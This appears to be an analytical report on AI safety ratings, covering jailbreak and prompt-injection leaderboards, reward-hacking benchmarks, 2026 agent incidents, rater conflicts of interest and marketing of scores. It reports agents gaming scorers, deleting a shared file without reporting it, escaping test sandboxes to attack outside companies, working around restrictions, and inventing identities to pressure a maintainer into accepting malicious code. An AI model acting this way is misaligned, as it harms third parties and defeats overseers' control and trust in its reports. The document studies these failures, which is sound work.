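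| Model | Company | Index score, July 2026 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2.66 | None found; over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 2.28 | None found; over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 0.65 | $58 for all domains, $24 for cyber alone |

FAR.AI's results put the four companies in the same order as the AI Safety Index, apart from the tie at the top. A random ranking of four companies would fit the Index this well one time in twelve, so the match could be luck. But the Index's reviewers can't have copied FAR.AI's results, which were published on 29 July, because the reviewers' evidence stopped in early June.

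The gaps between the companies match much less well. In the Index, Google DeepMind is 0.27 points behind OpenAI and 1.36 ahead of xAI. On the leaderboard, Gemini's safeguards cost at most about five times as much to defeat as Grok's, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's cost more than 46 times as much as Gemini's. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a C in the Index for current harms, which is supposed to cover how well safeguards resist attack. A customer who relied on that grade would have expected the two companies' models to be about equally hard to misuse.

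FAR.AI describes the leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". It held back some attacks, and its headline figures are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. OpenAI may also have had an advantage. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* describes how FAR.AI had earlier helped OpenAI test GPT-5 and improve that model's safeguards, so OpenAI could already have fixed the kinds of weakness that FAR.AI looks for.

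### How often agents cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which made the news on 2 December 2026, tracks agent behaviour. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. It comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety and security of AI models. Gray Swan writes the tests itself and keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data.

One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit for a task by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times.

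| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | Google DeepMind | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Several, including Z.ai | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

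OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. Five companies appear in both the table and the July 2026 Index, and ranking them by their best results in the table gives a rank correlation of 0.9 with the Index. If Google DeepMind is ranked by Gemini 3.8 Flash instead, it drops from third to last and the correlation falls to 0.6.

A company's grade is a poor guide to any particular model, and a buyer would do better to look up the model itself. Google's models differ from one another more than OpenAI's best model differs from Grok, and Anthropic's Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as its Opus 5.5. Small differences near the top mean little because the margins of error are wide, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

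Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned reward hacking during training went on to misbehave more seriously. If that finding holds generally, a high rate of reward hacking is a warning of more serious misbehavior as well as wasted work.

Google did best on another Gray Swan benchmark, which measures indirect prompt injection. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads while working. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives failure rates of 2.3% and 2.5% for two Gemini 4 models, with the Claude models close behind. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a 94.3% chance of giving in to at least one of 15 different attacks. Open-weight models did much worse than closed ones on this test, which is stronger evidence against Mistral's complaint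 about the Index than the reward hacking results, where the two worst models were closed.

Google did well on prompt injection but not on misuse. Single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. That fits FAR.AI's finding that Google's safeguards against misuse were weaker than OpenAI's, although the two groups tested different models.

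Gray Swan says it funds its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which is relevant when OpenAI ranks first. Nvidia is working with Gray Swan on 12 further benchmarks, but its model still scored very badly.

Other testers can reach very different results. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, an undated ranking from a security vendor, puts Grok 4.7 third. The ranking combines security with other measures of performance, so it may not directly contradict Gray Swan. Still, xAI could truthfully advertise a high place on one leaderboard while its model ranks second to last on another.

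### The benchmarks inside the Index

The current harms domain of the Index includes scores from four benchmarks:

- **HELM Safety**, from Stanford, averages five sets of questions. They cover harmful requests, social bias and whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests.
- **HELM AIR-Bench**, also from Stanford, tests models on risks that government regulations and company policies name.
- **TrustLLM** rates trustworthiness, including safety and ethics.
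- **The Center for AI Safety's benchmarks** cover resistance to misuse, honesty under pressure and whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, among other things.

The scores below come from the December 2025 edition, where 1 is the best possible score. They are in the Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) and *Stanford's HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025). Within HELM Safety, the companies differ most on HarmBench.

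| Company | HELM Safety average | HarmBench alone | AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| OpenAI | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Meta | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| xAI | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Z.ai | – | – | 0.55 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.79 |

The HELM Safety averages make the companies look more alike than they are. Nearly every model does well on four of the five parts, and on those alone all six companies would average between 0.95 and 0.98. The fifth part, a collection of harmful requests called HarmBench, separates them clearly. Google DeepMind scored 0.65 on it, while OpenAI scored 0.98. Google DeepMind's low score pointed to the same weakness that FAR.AI found eight months later in a newer Gemini model. A reviewer who looked only at the two companies' overall averages, 0.91 and 0.98, could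 easily have missed it.

Companies' scores vary more on AIR-Bench, and its ranking matches the Index only loosely. The rank correlation with the overall scores of December 2025 is 0.45, which could easily be chance with eight companies. xAI came fourth in that edition despite having the lowest AIR-Bench score, and Alibaba Cloud came last despite having the third highest. The reviewers saw the AIR-Bench scores, which if anything should have raised the correlation. The mismatch is less surprising because the benchmarks can count for only a small part of the overall score.

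Coverage is also incomplete. HELM Safety had no results for the Z.ai and Alibaba models intended for the Index, and the AIR-Bench results for both companies came from other models.

One of the Index's reviewers called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The Future of Life Institute agrees, and says benchmarks miss self-harm and psychosis linked to AI, wrongful deaths, effects on education, concentration of power and environmental damage. The benchmarks also mostly score a model's replies to set questions, so they provide little evidence about what an agent will do with a browser, a password and a difficult task. Most of the trouble in 2026 came from agents working in this way.

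### The incident record of 2026

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most were from May or June. The best-known case came in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

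Anthropic published its own account in October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

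Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, found more cases when it ran seven models a total of 122 times on cybersecurity challenges, starting in late July. *部分美国AI模型在测试中被发现持续实施有害行为* (Zhang, 2026) reports that agents in ten of those runs took 19 actions that clearly exceeded the limits of the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer, who rejected the code.

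The Institute had allowed internet access and switched off some of the companies' safeguards, and both companies replied that the conditions did not reflect normal use. That is a fair point about the risk to customers but a weaker defence of the models, because the safeguards exist to catch behaviour like this and the Institute hadn't asked the models to do it. Lü's *英国AI安全机构披露：Anthropic与OpenAI模型在安全测试中失控* (2026) reports that the Institute partly blamed its own test design but still found the deception more serious than it had expected. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the Institute also doesn't know when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

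The two companies with the highest grades in the Index have the longest lists of published incidents. Taken at face value, this suggests that the Index's ranking is reversed.

### Why incident counts mislead

A company that looks for incidents finds more of them. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face and four other organisations, Anthropic reviewed its tests and found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three companies, as Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again* reports. Anthropic's count rose because it checked, whereas a competitor with the same incidents would still have a count of zero if it had never reviewed its tests.

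Outside testers also concentrate on the leading companies. In an earlier study, the British institute found that all five models it tested tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. All five came from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the study can't show whether Mistral's or DeepSeek's models would have cheated less.

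Incidents can take months to come to light. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A comparison of the companies in August would have missed it. Incident totals also depend on what is counted, and the British test produced ten incidents if one counts runs or 19 if one counts actions.

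The biggest distortion probably comes from differences in use. Suppose company A runs many agents and investigates carefully, while company B runs few and rarely checks:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that agents carry out | 10 million | 500,000 |
| Incidents that occur | 40 | 20 |
| Share that the company finds and publishes | 50% | 10% |
| Published incidents | 20 | 2 |
| Published incidents per million tasks | 2 | 4 |
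| Actual incidents per million tasks | 4 | 40 |

Company A has published ten times as many incidents as company B, even though B's agents misbehave ten times as often. Dividing each company's incidents by its number of tasks ranks the companies correctly but makes B look only twice as bad as A. Correcting the remaining error would require knowing how many incidents each company misses, which the company itself may not know.

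User reports don't solve this problem. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 accounts of agents misbehaving, mostly from forums and sites that programmers use. An AI classifier rated 3.4% of them severe and 79% minor or negligible. The site labels them "reports, not verified events". They are useful for learning what kinds of things go wrong, but a popular coding agent will attract more complaints than an obscure one even if it is more reliable, and the site has no usage figures to correct for that.

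### What a sound test would need

To find out whether higher grades predict fewer incidents, a researcher would need each company's number of incidents per unit of use, such as per million agent tasks. Every company would have to define incidents and rate their severity in the same way. Reporting would also have to be mandatory and independently checked, for example by an audit, because otherwise companies that reported their incidents honestly would look worse than those that didn't.

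The grades would also have to come before the incidents. The July 2026 Index has an indicator for major incidents, so its grades would already partly reflect incidents from that spring. The December 2025 edition is a better choice because the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for it on 8 November 2025, before any of the 2026 cases.

Even with perfect data, nine companies are so few that the rank correlation between grades and incident rates would have to reach about 0.7 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Serious incidents are also rare, which makes a clean record hard to interpret. A company whose agents completed 100,000 tasks without a serious incident could still have a true rate as high as 30 per million tasks, at the usual 95% confidence level. That is higher than the rate of four per million for Company A in the example above, which had 40 incidents.

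Nobody appears to have published a test like this, and the usage figures it requires aren't public. A researcher could already run a more modest test, because Gray Swan runs new models through the same tasks whether or not their developers disclose anything. The researcher could check how well the July 2026 grades predict the results for models released afterwards. This would show whether the grades are related to how models behave under test, but not how often the models cause harm in use.

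## How independent are the raters?

The Future of Life Institute takes no money from the companies it grades, and Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch without any funding. But some raters have other ties and interests. The Institute campaigns for laws that would restrict the companies, and two of its five directors have ties to Anthropic or Google DeepMind. One of its reviewers worked as a paid expert for Elon Musk's side in a lawsuit against OpenAI. SaferAI scored a safety framework that it had helped the company write. These ties don't prove that any grade is wrong, but outsiders can't fully check whether they affect the Index because the Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

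### Who pays for the AI Safety Index?

The Future of Life Institute relies mostly on a 2021 gift from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* puts the gift at $665.8 million. According to the Institute's *Finances*, part of the gift serves as an endowment and Buterin has no role in decisions.

On an earlier version of that page, the Future of Life Institute reported spending about $17 million in 2024 and receiving only $85,000 from individual and new donors. In 2025 it spent $46.2 million, including $26.7 million on grants and $5.8 million on media and outreach. Its reserves are large enough that it can give a company a failing grade without worrying about its income.

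Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, paid for the Institute's first research grants and later started xAI, one of the rated companies. Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* gives the amount of the grants as $10 million, and in 2022 it still listed Musk as an adviser. Other past funders include the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which gave $1.9 million, according to the EA Forum. The Institute now refuses donations from "Big Tech" and from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence, naming Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI as examples.

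That rule covers companies but not the people who own shares in them. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has donated to the Institute and has been a director since it began. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* lists him among the early investors who could profit from Anthropic's share offering. According to SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn*, he also sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety, whose benchmarks the Index uses, and is a former investor director of DeepMind. Another director of the Institute, Victoria Krakovna, is a research scientist at Google DeepMind (Future of Life Institute, *Victoria Krakovna*). The Institute's board has ties to the companies that ranked first and third in July 2026.

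The Future of Life Institute's directors don't grade companies, but they oversee the organisation whose staff choose the companies, indicators and reviewers. The Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) requires directors to declare a potential conflict and leave the room while the others vote on it. It mainly covers transactions, such as pay and contracts. A director with shares in Anthropic would clearly have to declare them before a vote on buying something from Anthropic. It is less clear what the policy would require if the board discussed which safety practices the Index should reward.

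### A rater that also campaigns

The Future of Life Institute wants stricter AI laws, and low grades in its own Index strengthen its case for them. Its *Our people* page lists 20 of its 38 staff under policy, and in February 2026 it announced a multimillion-dollar national campaign for AI safety rules.

This interest probably doesn't explain the low grades by itself, since AI Lab Watch has no lobbying budget and still gave its top company only 27%. The two raters are not fully independent, though, because Stein-Perlman shares the Institute's concern about catastrophe. The interest also applies to all nine companies, so it gives the Institute no obvious reason to rank one above another.

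One indicator comes directly from the Institute's campaigning. Companies receive credit for endorsing the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the Institute organised the statement. Hardin (2026) announces it for the Institute in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, which defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

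Z.ai is the only rated company whose chief executive signed. The Future of Life Institute also counted signatures from six current employees at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI, but none from those companies' leaders. The institute argues that an endorsement publicly commits a company to restraint.

That is a weak reason to include the indicator in a safety rating. A company can manage its risks carefully and still oppose a ban, and a signature doesn't guarantee good practice. Z.ai got an F for existential safety, the domain that covers preparation for the systems the statement would ban.

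With equal weights, the indicator could move a company's overall score by only about 0.07, the same as the indicator on answering the Institute's survey. But Z.ai finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, so the indicator could have decided which of them came fifth. These two indicators, which both concern how companies respond to the Institute itself, make up a fifth of the indicators on information sharing.

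The Institute's definition of the indicator describes the statement as an open letter backed by a broad coalition but omits the Institute's own role. The Institute had announced that role publicly, so the omission is neither concealment nor misuse. But it should disclose on the grading sheet that it is crediting companies for joining its own campaign.

### Were the reviewers free of conflicts?

The Institute reports that it selected panel members for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest". This is hard to reconcile with the work of Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has served on all four panels. In the spring of 2026, he was an expert witness for Musk, who accused OpenAI of betraying its promise to remain a nonprofit.

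Piedmont Exedra reported that Russell had written an expert report on AI safety before the trial and that OpenAI tried to exclude his testimony as unreliable. The judge allowed most of it but barred him from discussing extinction. He testified on 4 May, and the Institute sent its grading sheets to the panel on 3 June.

AP reported Russell's fee as $5,000 an hour. The Verge's *We now have a very boring expert witness testifying to AI risks* reported $4,000 an hour for the first 40 hours, which would come to $160,000, and $1,500 an hour after that. Either fee is large enough that readers of the Index would want to know about the work, but Russell's biography in the July 2026 report mentions his textbook and awards and not the case.

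Two rated companies had an interest in the case. OpenAI was a defendant and argued that Musk was trying to slow its growth and strengthen xAI, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026). xAI then received an F in the Index, the lowest grade, so favouritism can't have raised its overall letter grade, although it could in principle have raised the underlying score.

A harsh grade for OpenAI would be harder to detect. OpenAI scored 2.28, which is 0.02 short of a C+. Suppose four reviewers graded it in one domain, and three gave it a C+ while the fourth gave it a D. The average would be 1.98, a C-, but without the fourth reviewer it would be 2.3, a C+. That one reviewer would lower OpenAI's overall score by about 0.05, more than the 0.02 by which it missed a C+.

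The example is hypothetical, and there is no evidence that Russell graded OpenAI unfairly. The Institute's account of its method doesn't specify which domains he graded. In court he criticised the "winner take all" race for advanced AI in general, which applies to xAI as much as to OpenAI. He has also warned about AI risk for years, so Musk's lawyers may have hired him for views he already held.

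The Institute's own conflict-of-interest policy is a useful standard, although it covers directors, officers, committee members and staff, and doesn't mention outside reviewers. Under the policy, a potential conflict exists when there is even an appearance that a competing interest may influence someone. A reviewer who had just worked for a company's opponent in court would have a potential conflict. An actual conflict requires an interest so strong that the person can't reasonably be expected to judge independently, and it is debatable whether Russell's work created one. The Institute could defend its statement by using the definition of an actual conflict, but it should still have disclosed the work.

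Other reviewers have weaker or better-disclosed ties. Sneha Revanur is the founder and president of Encode, a youth-led organisation that advocates regulating AI. One of the Index's indicators covers companies' positions on AI safety laws, so she could be judging companies on whether they support the kind of law Encode advocates. Readers can allow for this because her biography describes Encode's work.

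Robert Trager leads work on international governance at GovAI. GovAI's board includes Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*. This connection seems too remote to be a serious concern. Disqualifying raters over such connections would exclude much of the small field of AI governance.

### SaferAI and G42

SaferAI helped write G42's safety framework and then scored it. Stelling and colleagues ranked G42 third of twelve companies, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. SaferAI disclosed its role in writing the framework.

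Outsiders who suspect that SaferAI graded G42 too generously can compare the reasons for G42's 65 scores with those for other companies. It is harder to detect whether advisers who know what a rater looks for have suggested those provisions to a company, because every score can still be correct. Such advice may well have improved G42's framework, but G42's three-point lead over Meta could partly reflect access to SaferAI's advice rather than greater concern about risk.

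SaferAI also has an interest in promoting its method, because its ratings will become more influential if governments adopt its approach. Its founder, Siméon Campos, is a technical expert at international and European standards bodies, according to the OECD's *Siméon Campos*. Its head of policy works to get policymakers to promote appropriate risk management for general-purpose AI, according to the OECD's *Chloé Touzet*. This interest is a reason for care when SaferAI argues that its criteria are the right ones, but it doesn't favour any particular company.

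SaferAI appealed for donations on the funding site Manifund. Its leaders planned to spend the next $300,000 partly on hiring researchers and paying Campos, who had been living on other grants. They estimated that they could use more than €2 million in total. Unlike the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI has had to keep raising money, and widely reported ratings probably help it do so.

### Comparison with credit agencies

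Credit rating agencies have a more direct conflict of interest. Companies that issue bonds pay agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate those bonds, so a strict agency can lose business to a more lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed.

No AI company pays the Future of Life Institute for its grade, so a company that gets an F can't respond by taking its business to another rater. The testers of AI models are closer to credit rating agencies, which are paid by the companies they rate, since Gray Swan sells evaluations to developers and FAR.AI has helped OpenAI with its safeguards.

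SaferAI's work for G42 resembles a different problem in the credit industry, where rating agencies also advised banks on how to structure securities to get a high rating. American regulators later restricted this practice. The concern applies whether or not G42 paid SaferAI, because a rater that has helped write a document may find it hard to judge that document impartially.

Not charging AI companies fees removes the pressure to grade them generously, but it doesn't ensure accuracy. Credit raters can check their ratings against whether borrowers repay or default. A campaigning organisation that grades AI companies too harshly may never get such clear evidence of its mistake.

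### Does averaging remove the problem?

The Institute could reply that most qualified experts have some ties. People who understand these companies have often worked with them, advised their critics or taken a public position on what they do. A panel without them would be more independent but probably less competent. This is a good reason to keep Russell on the panel, and also a reason to list reviewers' ties instead of telling readers that there are no conflicts.

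Each domain score is also an average across reviewers, so with four reviewers, each accounts for only a quarter of it. But averaging reduces only biases that differ from person to person. If most of the panel shares the Institute's view of catastrophic risk, the scores will still reflect that view. Russell signed the Superintelligence Statement, and another reviewer, David Krueger, initiated a well-known statement on AI risk.

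The Institute also publishes the evidence it gives reviewers, so anyone can check it and assign their own grades. This guards against false claims about a company, but less well against a biased reviewer, because readers can't see who gave which grade. Because SaferAI published its reasons, its work for G42 is much easier to scrutinise than Russell's part in the Index.

Confidentiality probably lets reviewers be frank about powerful companies that might otherwise pressure them. But only the Institute can recalculate OpenAI's grade without Russell's marks, so outsiders can't rule out that he made the difference between a C+ and a C.

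The larger gaps don't depend on any one reviewer in this way. OpenAI finished 1.63 points ahead of xAI. Even if each domain had only three reviewers, and one person gave OpenAI an A+ and xAI an F in all six domains, that person would account for only 1.43 points of the gap.

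## How are the scores used in marketing and fundraising?

IBM makes the clearest commercial use of one of these scores, citing its 95% for transparency to help sell its Granite language models. Anthropic also presents itself to customers and investors as safety-minded, but on the cover of its share prospectus it cites its legal structure rather than a grade. Some journalists have described the company ranked first in the AI Safety Index as the "safest". US advertising law would restrict a company that made the same claim, but it doesn't cover news reporting.

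### IBM's 95%

IBM Research reports in *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* that the company's score was the highest in the history of the Foundation Model Transparency Index and 23 percentage points above the next-best model. It adds that outside validation gives Granite "even further credentials to back up the sales pitch".

The article correctly describes the score as a measure of transparency. Its title makes a broader claim, since responsible AI also includes fairness and privacy. That would be a misuse of the score if the 95% were IBM's only evidence, but IBM also describes vetting its training data, working with outsiders who try to make its models misbehave, and writing about 80 policies on how Granite should answer sensitive questions. The score also doesn't support IBM's claim that Granite models "can withstand adversarial attacks", because the index doesn't measure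 that.

IBM has also used the score against its competitors. In an announcement about its standing with the research firm Gartner, IBM cites the 95% under "industry-leading trust and transparency standards" and adds that most other developers' scores declined. They declined partly because Stanford CRFM had made several indicators harder to meet. The harder test makes IBM's own result more impressive, but IBM's comparison is a mild misuse of the scores because it omits this change, which would affect how people read its competitors' results.

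The same announcement gives the score just after describing Granite 4.0. The researchers had assessed the earlier Granite 3.3, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *IBM Granite 4.0 Achieves 2x Faster AI Inference Speeds*. IBM credits the score to the Granite "family", which is accurate enough, but a buyer of Granite 4.0 would need to check that IBM has disclosed the same information about that model.

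### Other people's use of IBM's scores

Other publishers have made stronger claims about IBM's results than IBM did. In May 2024, IBM (2024) called Granite "one of the most transparent LLMs in the world". Quantum Zeitgeist's *IBM Granite Tops Stanford AI Transparency Index*, which appears to cover the same edition, repeats that claim in its text but puts IBM first in its title. CIO Dive reported that Granite was not the highest-scoring model among the 14 providers assessed that May, so the title clearly misuses the result. A reader who finds it today could easily miss the error, because IBM did come first in the next edition.

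Quantum Zeitgeist's later article claims that IBM's transparency lets businesses use AI with "greater reliability, accuracy, and control". Good documentation may well help a buyer control a model, but a well-documented model can still give wrong answers. The index doesn't score accuracy, so using it to support a claim about accuracy is also misuse.

*The transparency divergence in AI*, by the Norwegian testing and certification company Nemko, is more careful. It presents IBM's rise from 64% to 95% as evidence of transparency and auditability, and says that IBM "does not pretend to beat other labs on quality". Nemko gains if buyers want this kind of evidence, but that interest is obvious from its business.

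Buyers can use a score to help decide which questions to ask. eWEEK advises purchasing teams to request current test results, independent tests where they exist, incident-response procedures and explanations for any changes to safety commitments. The same requests would apply whether a vendor scored a C+ or an F.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic sells to businesses partly on its reputation for safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to businesses, because "businesses value trust and reliability."

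Anthropic makes a version of this argument to investors on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of other people it affects and a stated public purpose. The company says this structure is consistent with its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". The cover also describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can generally elect a majority of its board.

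Legal structure is also one of the Index's 37 indicators, and Anthropic got a B for governance. But legal structure is only indirect evidence of safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body".

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus deal with risks. Anthropic warns that its dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models could damage its reputation and lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. It also warns that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as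 a result". That warning also matters for the ratings, because the raters rely heavily on companies' own tests.

Nolan calls Anthropic's risk disclosures perhaps the wildest from any company trying to go public. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and the costs it would accept for safety, to sound like a normal company. Both could be right, since Nolan is comparing Anthropic with other companies and Mowshowitz is writing for readers who already know Anthropic's views.

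Outside promoters also use Anthropic's structure as a selling point. *Meet the father of Claude*, by the investment firm InterCapital, argues that this structure and a steady flow of safety research have made the company the "default choice" for customers in finance, law, defence and healthcare. The claim about defence is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which the company is challenging in court.

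### Shareholder proposals

Investors pressing Alphabet, Google's parent company, have used evidence other than safety ratings. Open MIC's *AI and Misinformation* (2026) describes a shareholder proposal that cites research on Google's products, including a finding that Gemini's search overviews spread false claims nearly 17% of the time. Shareholders can connect that finding to Alphabet's business more easily than they can a C grade for Google DeepMind.

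Another group of investors wants a committee of Alphabet's board to oversee AI. SHARE, a Canadian organisation that works with institutional investors, lists Meta and Microsoft among the companies that already have such an arrangement. Meta is ahead of Alphabet by this measure, although Google DeepMind scores well above Meta in the Index.

A web search finds no shareholder proposals that cite a company's AI safety grade. This is weak evidence that none exist, because the full text of a proposal could cite a grade that no press release mentions. A grade would suit the format because it is short, and US rules limit a proposal and its supporting statement to 500 words. But the proposal would compete with many others for investors' attention. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* describes a single ballot with proposals on visas, Gaza, hate speech, privacy, child safety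 and climate goals, among other subjects.

### From first place to "safest"

Many headlines about the Index emphasise how badly the industry did, such as AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) and Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The Los Angeles Times covered the previous edition in *Mostly low grades for tech firms on AI safety efforts* (Lee, 2025) and printed the leaders' C-plus directly below the headline.

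The word "safest" has appeared in headlines since the Index's first edition. The Future of Life Institute lists TIME's "Which AI Companies Are the Safest—and Least Safe?" among coverage of the Index from December 2024. A day later, IEEE Spectrum described the same results as "Lousy Grades". Anthropic had the highest grade, a C. TIME's headline is about how the companies compare, which the Index does show, so it isn't misuse by itself, but anyone who read only the headline would not have learned how low the grades were.

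Krishan's phrase "The safest AI company in the world" claims more than the panel's grades support, since the panel did not grade companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. Krishan gives the C+ two paragraphs later, which lets readers correct their first impression, but a company that quoted only the opening would leave the grade out.

Some press reports misstate what the reviewers graded. The headline of *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports very low marks for Meta, DeepSeek and xAI on "an existential safety index". All three companies got a D overall, so the headline misuses a partial score by presenting it as a separate rating, although the article does report the overall grades. A photo caption in The Independent implied that the reviewers had rated products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, but the article correctly described a study of companies.

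The Institute's own publicity also emphasises rank. *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) announced the July 2025 edition, in which Google DeepMind's score rose, but by less than OpenAI's. The full headline does add that all the companies were still falling short.

The Future of Life Institute writes on its page for the July 2026 edition that Mistral "scored dead last on safety". This treats a score for practices and disclosure as a score for safety, as does calling a company "safest". The page also reports that reviewers judged even the constructive work on existential safety "entirely inadequate", which is hard to reconcile with calling any of the companies safe. The page includes no conditions for companies that want to quote their grades.

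Max Tegmark, the Institute's chair, and Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering, cautioned Krishan against concluding that American companies with closed models are safer than Chinese companies with open ones. xAI, an American company with closed models, had scored almost as badly as DeepSeek.

### How companies answered their grades

Companies have mostly replied to poor or mediocre grades in general terms. In July 2025, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told the press that the reports by the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI had not considered "all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts" (The Guardian's *AI firms ‘unprepared’ for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns* (2025)). This objection is stronger against SaferAI's ratings, which score only frameworks, than against the Future of Life Institute's Index. Google DeepMind did not name the missing work, which makes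 the objection harder to judge.

*AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (Kachwala, 2025), a Reuters article, includes companies' replies to the December 2025 edition of the Index. OpenAI said it shares its frameworks and research and "rigorously" tests its models. Google DeepMind promised to keep improving safety and governance as its models advance. In their replies, neither company identified an error in the Index or addressed its main criticism, that no company had a robust strategy for controlling superintelligent systems. xAI sent what appeared to be an automated reply, "Legacy media lies", which may not reflect anyone's view of the grade.

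Anthropic, Meta and the three Chinese companies did not respond. Anthropic passed up a chance to promote its first-place rank, perhaps because it had little to gain from commenting on a study that found the whole industry inadequate.

In July 2026, Mistral disputed the rating method and used its F grade to argue for its products. It told Axios that letting a few companies decide "behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" is also a risk, and that open models are the check on that risk. Mistral openly challenged the score rather than citing it as evidence for something it can't show, so this isn't misuse.

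### The legal line between praise and a factual claim

US law distinguishes between vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, and specific claims that a buyer could rely on. The Lanham Act lets companies sue competitors for false advertising, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive advertisers. In a case decided in 2000, Pizza Hut challenged Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." A federal appeals court held that the slogan alone was puffery but became a factual claim when Papa John's used it with specific comparisons of sauce and dough. Papa John's still won, because Pizza Hut hadn't shown that the claim influenced what customers bought.

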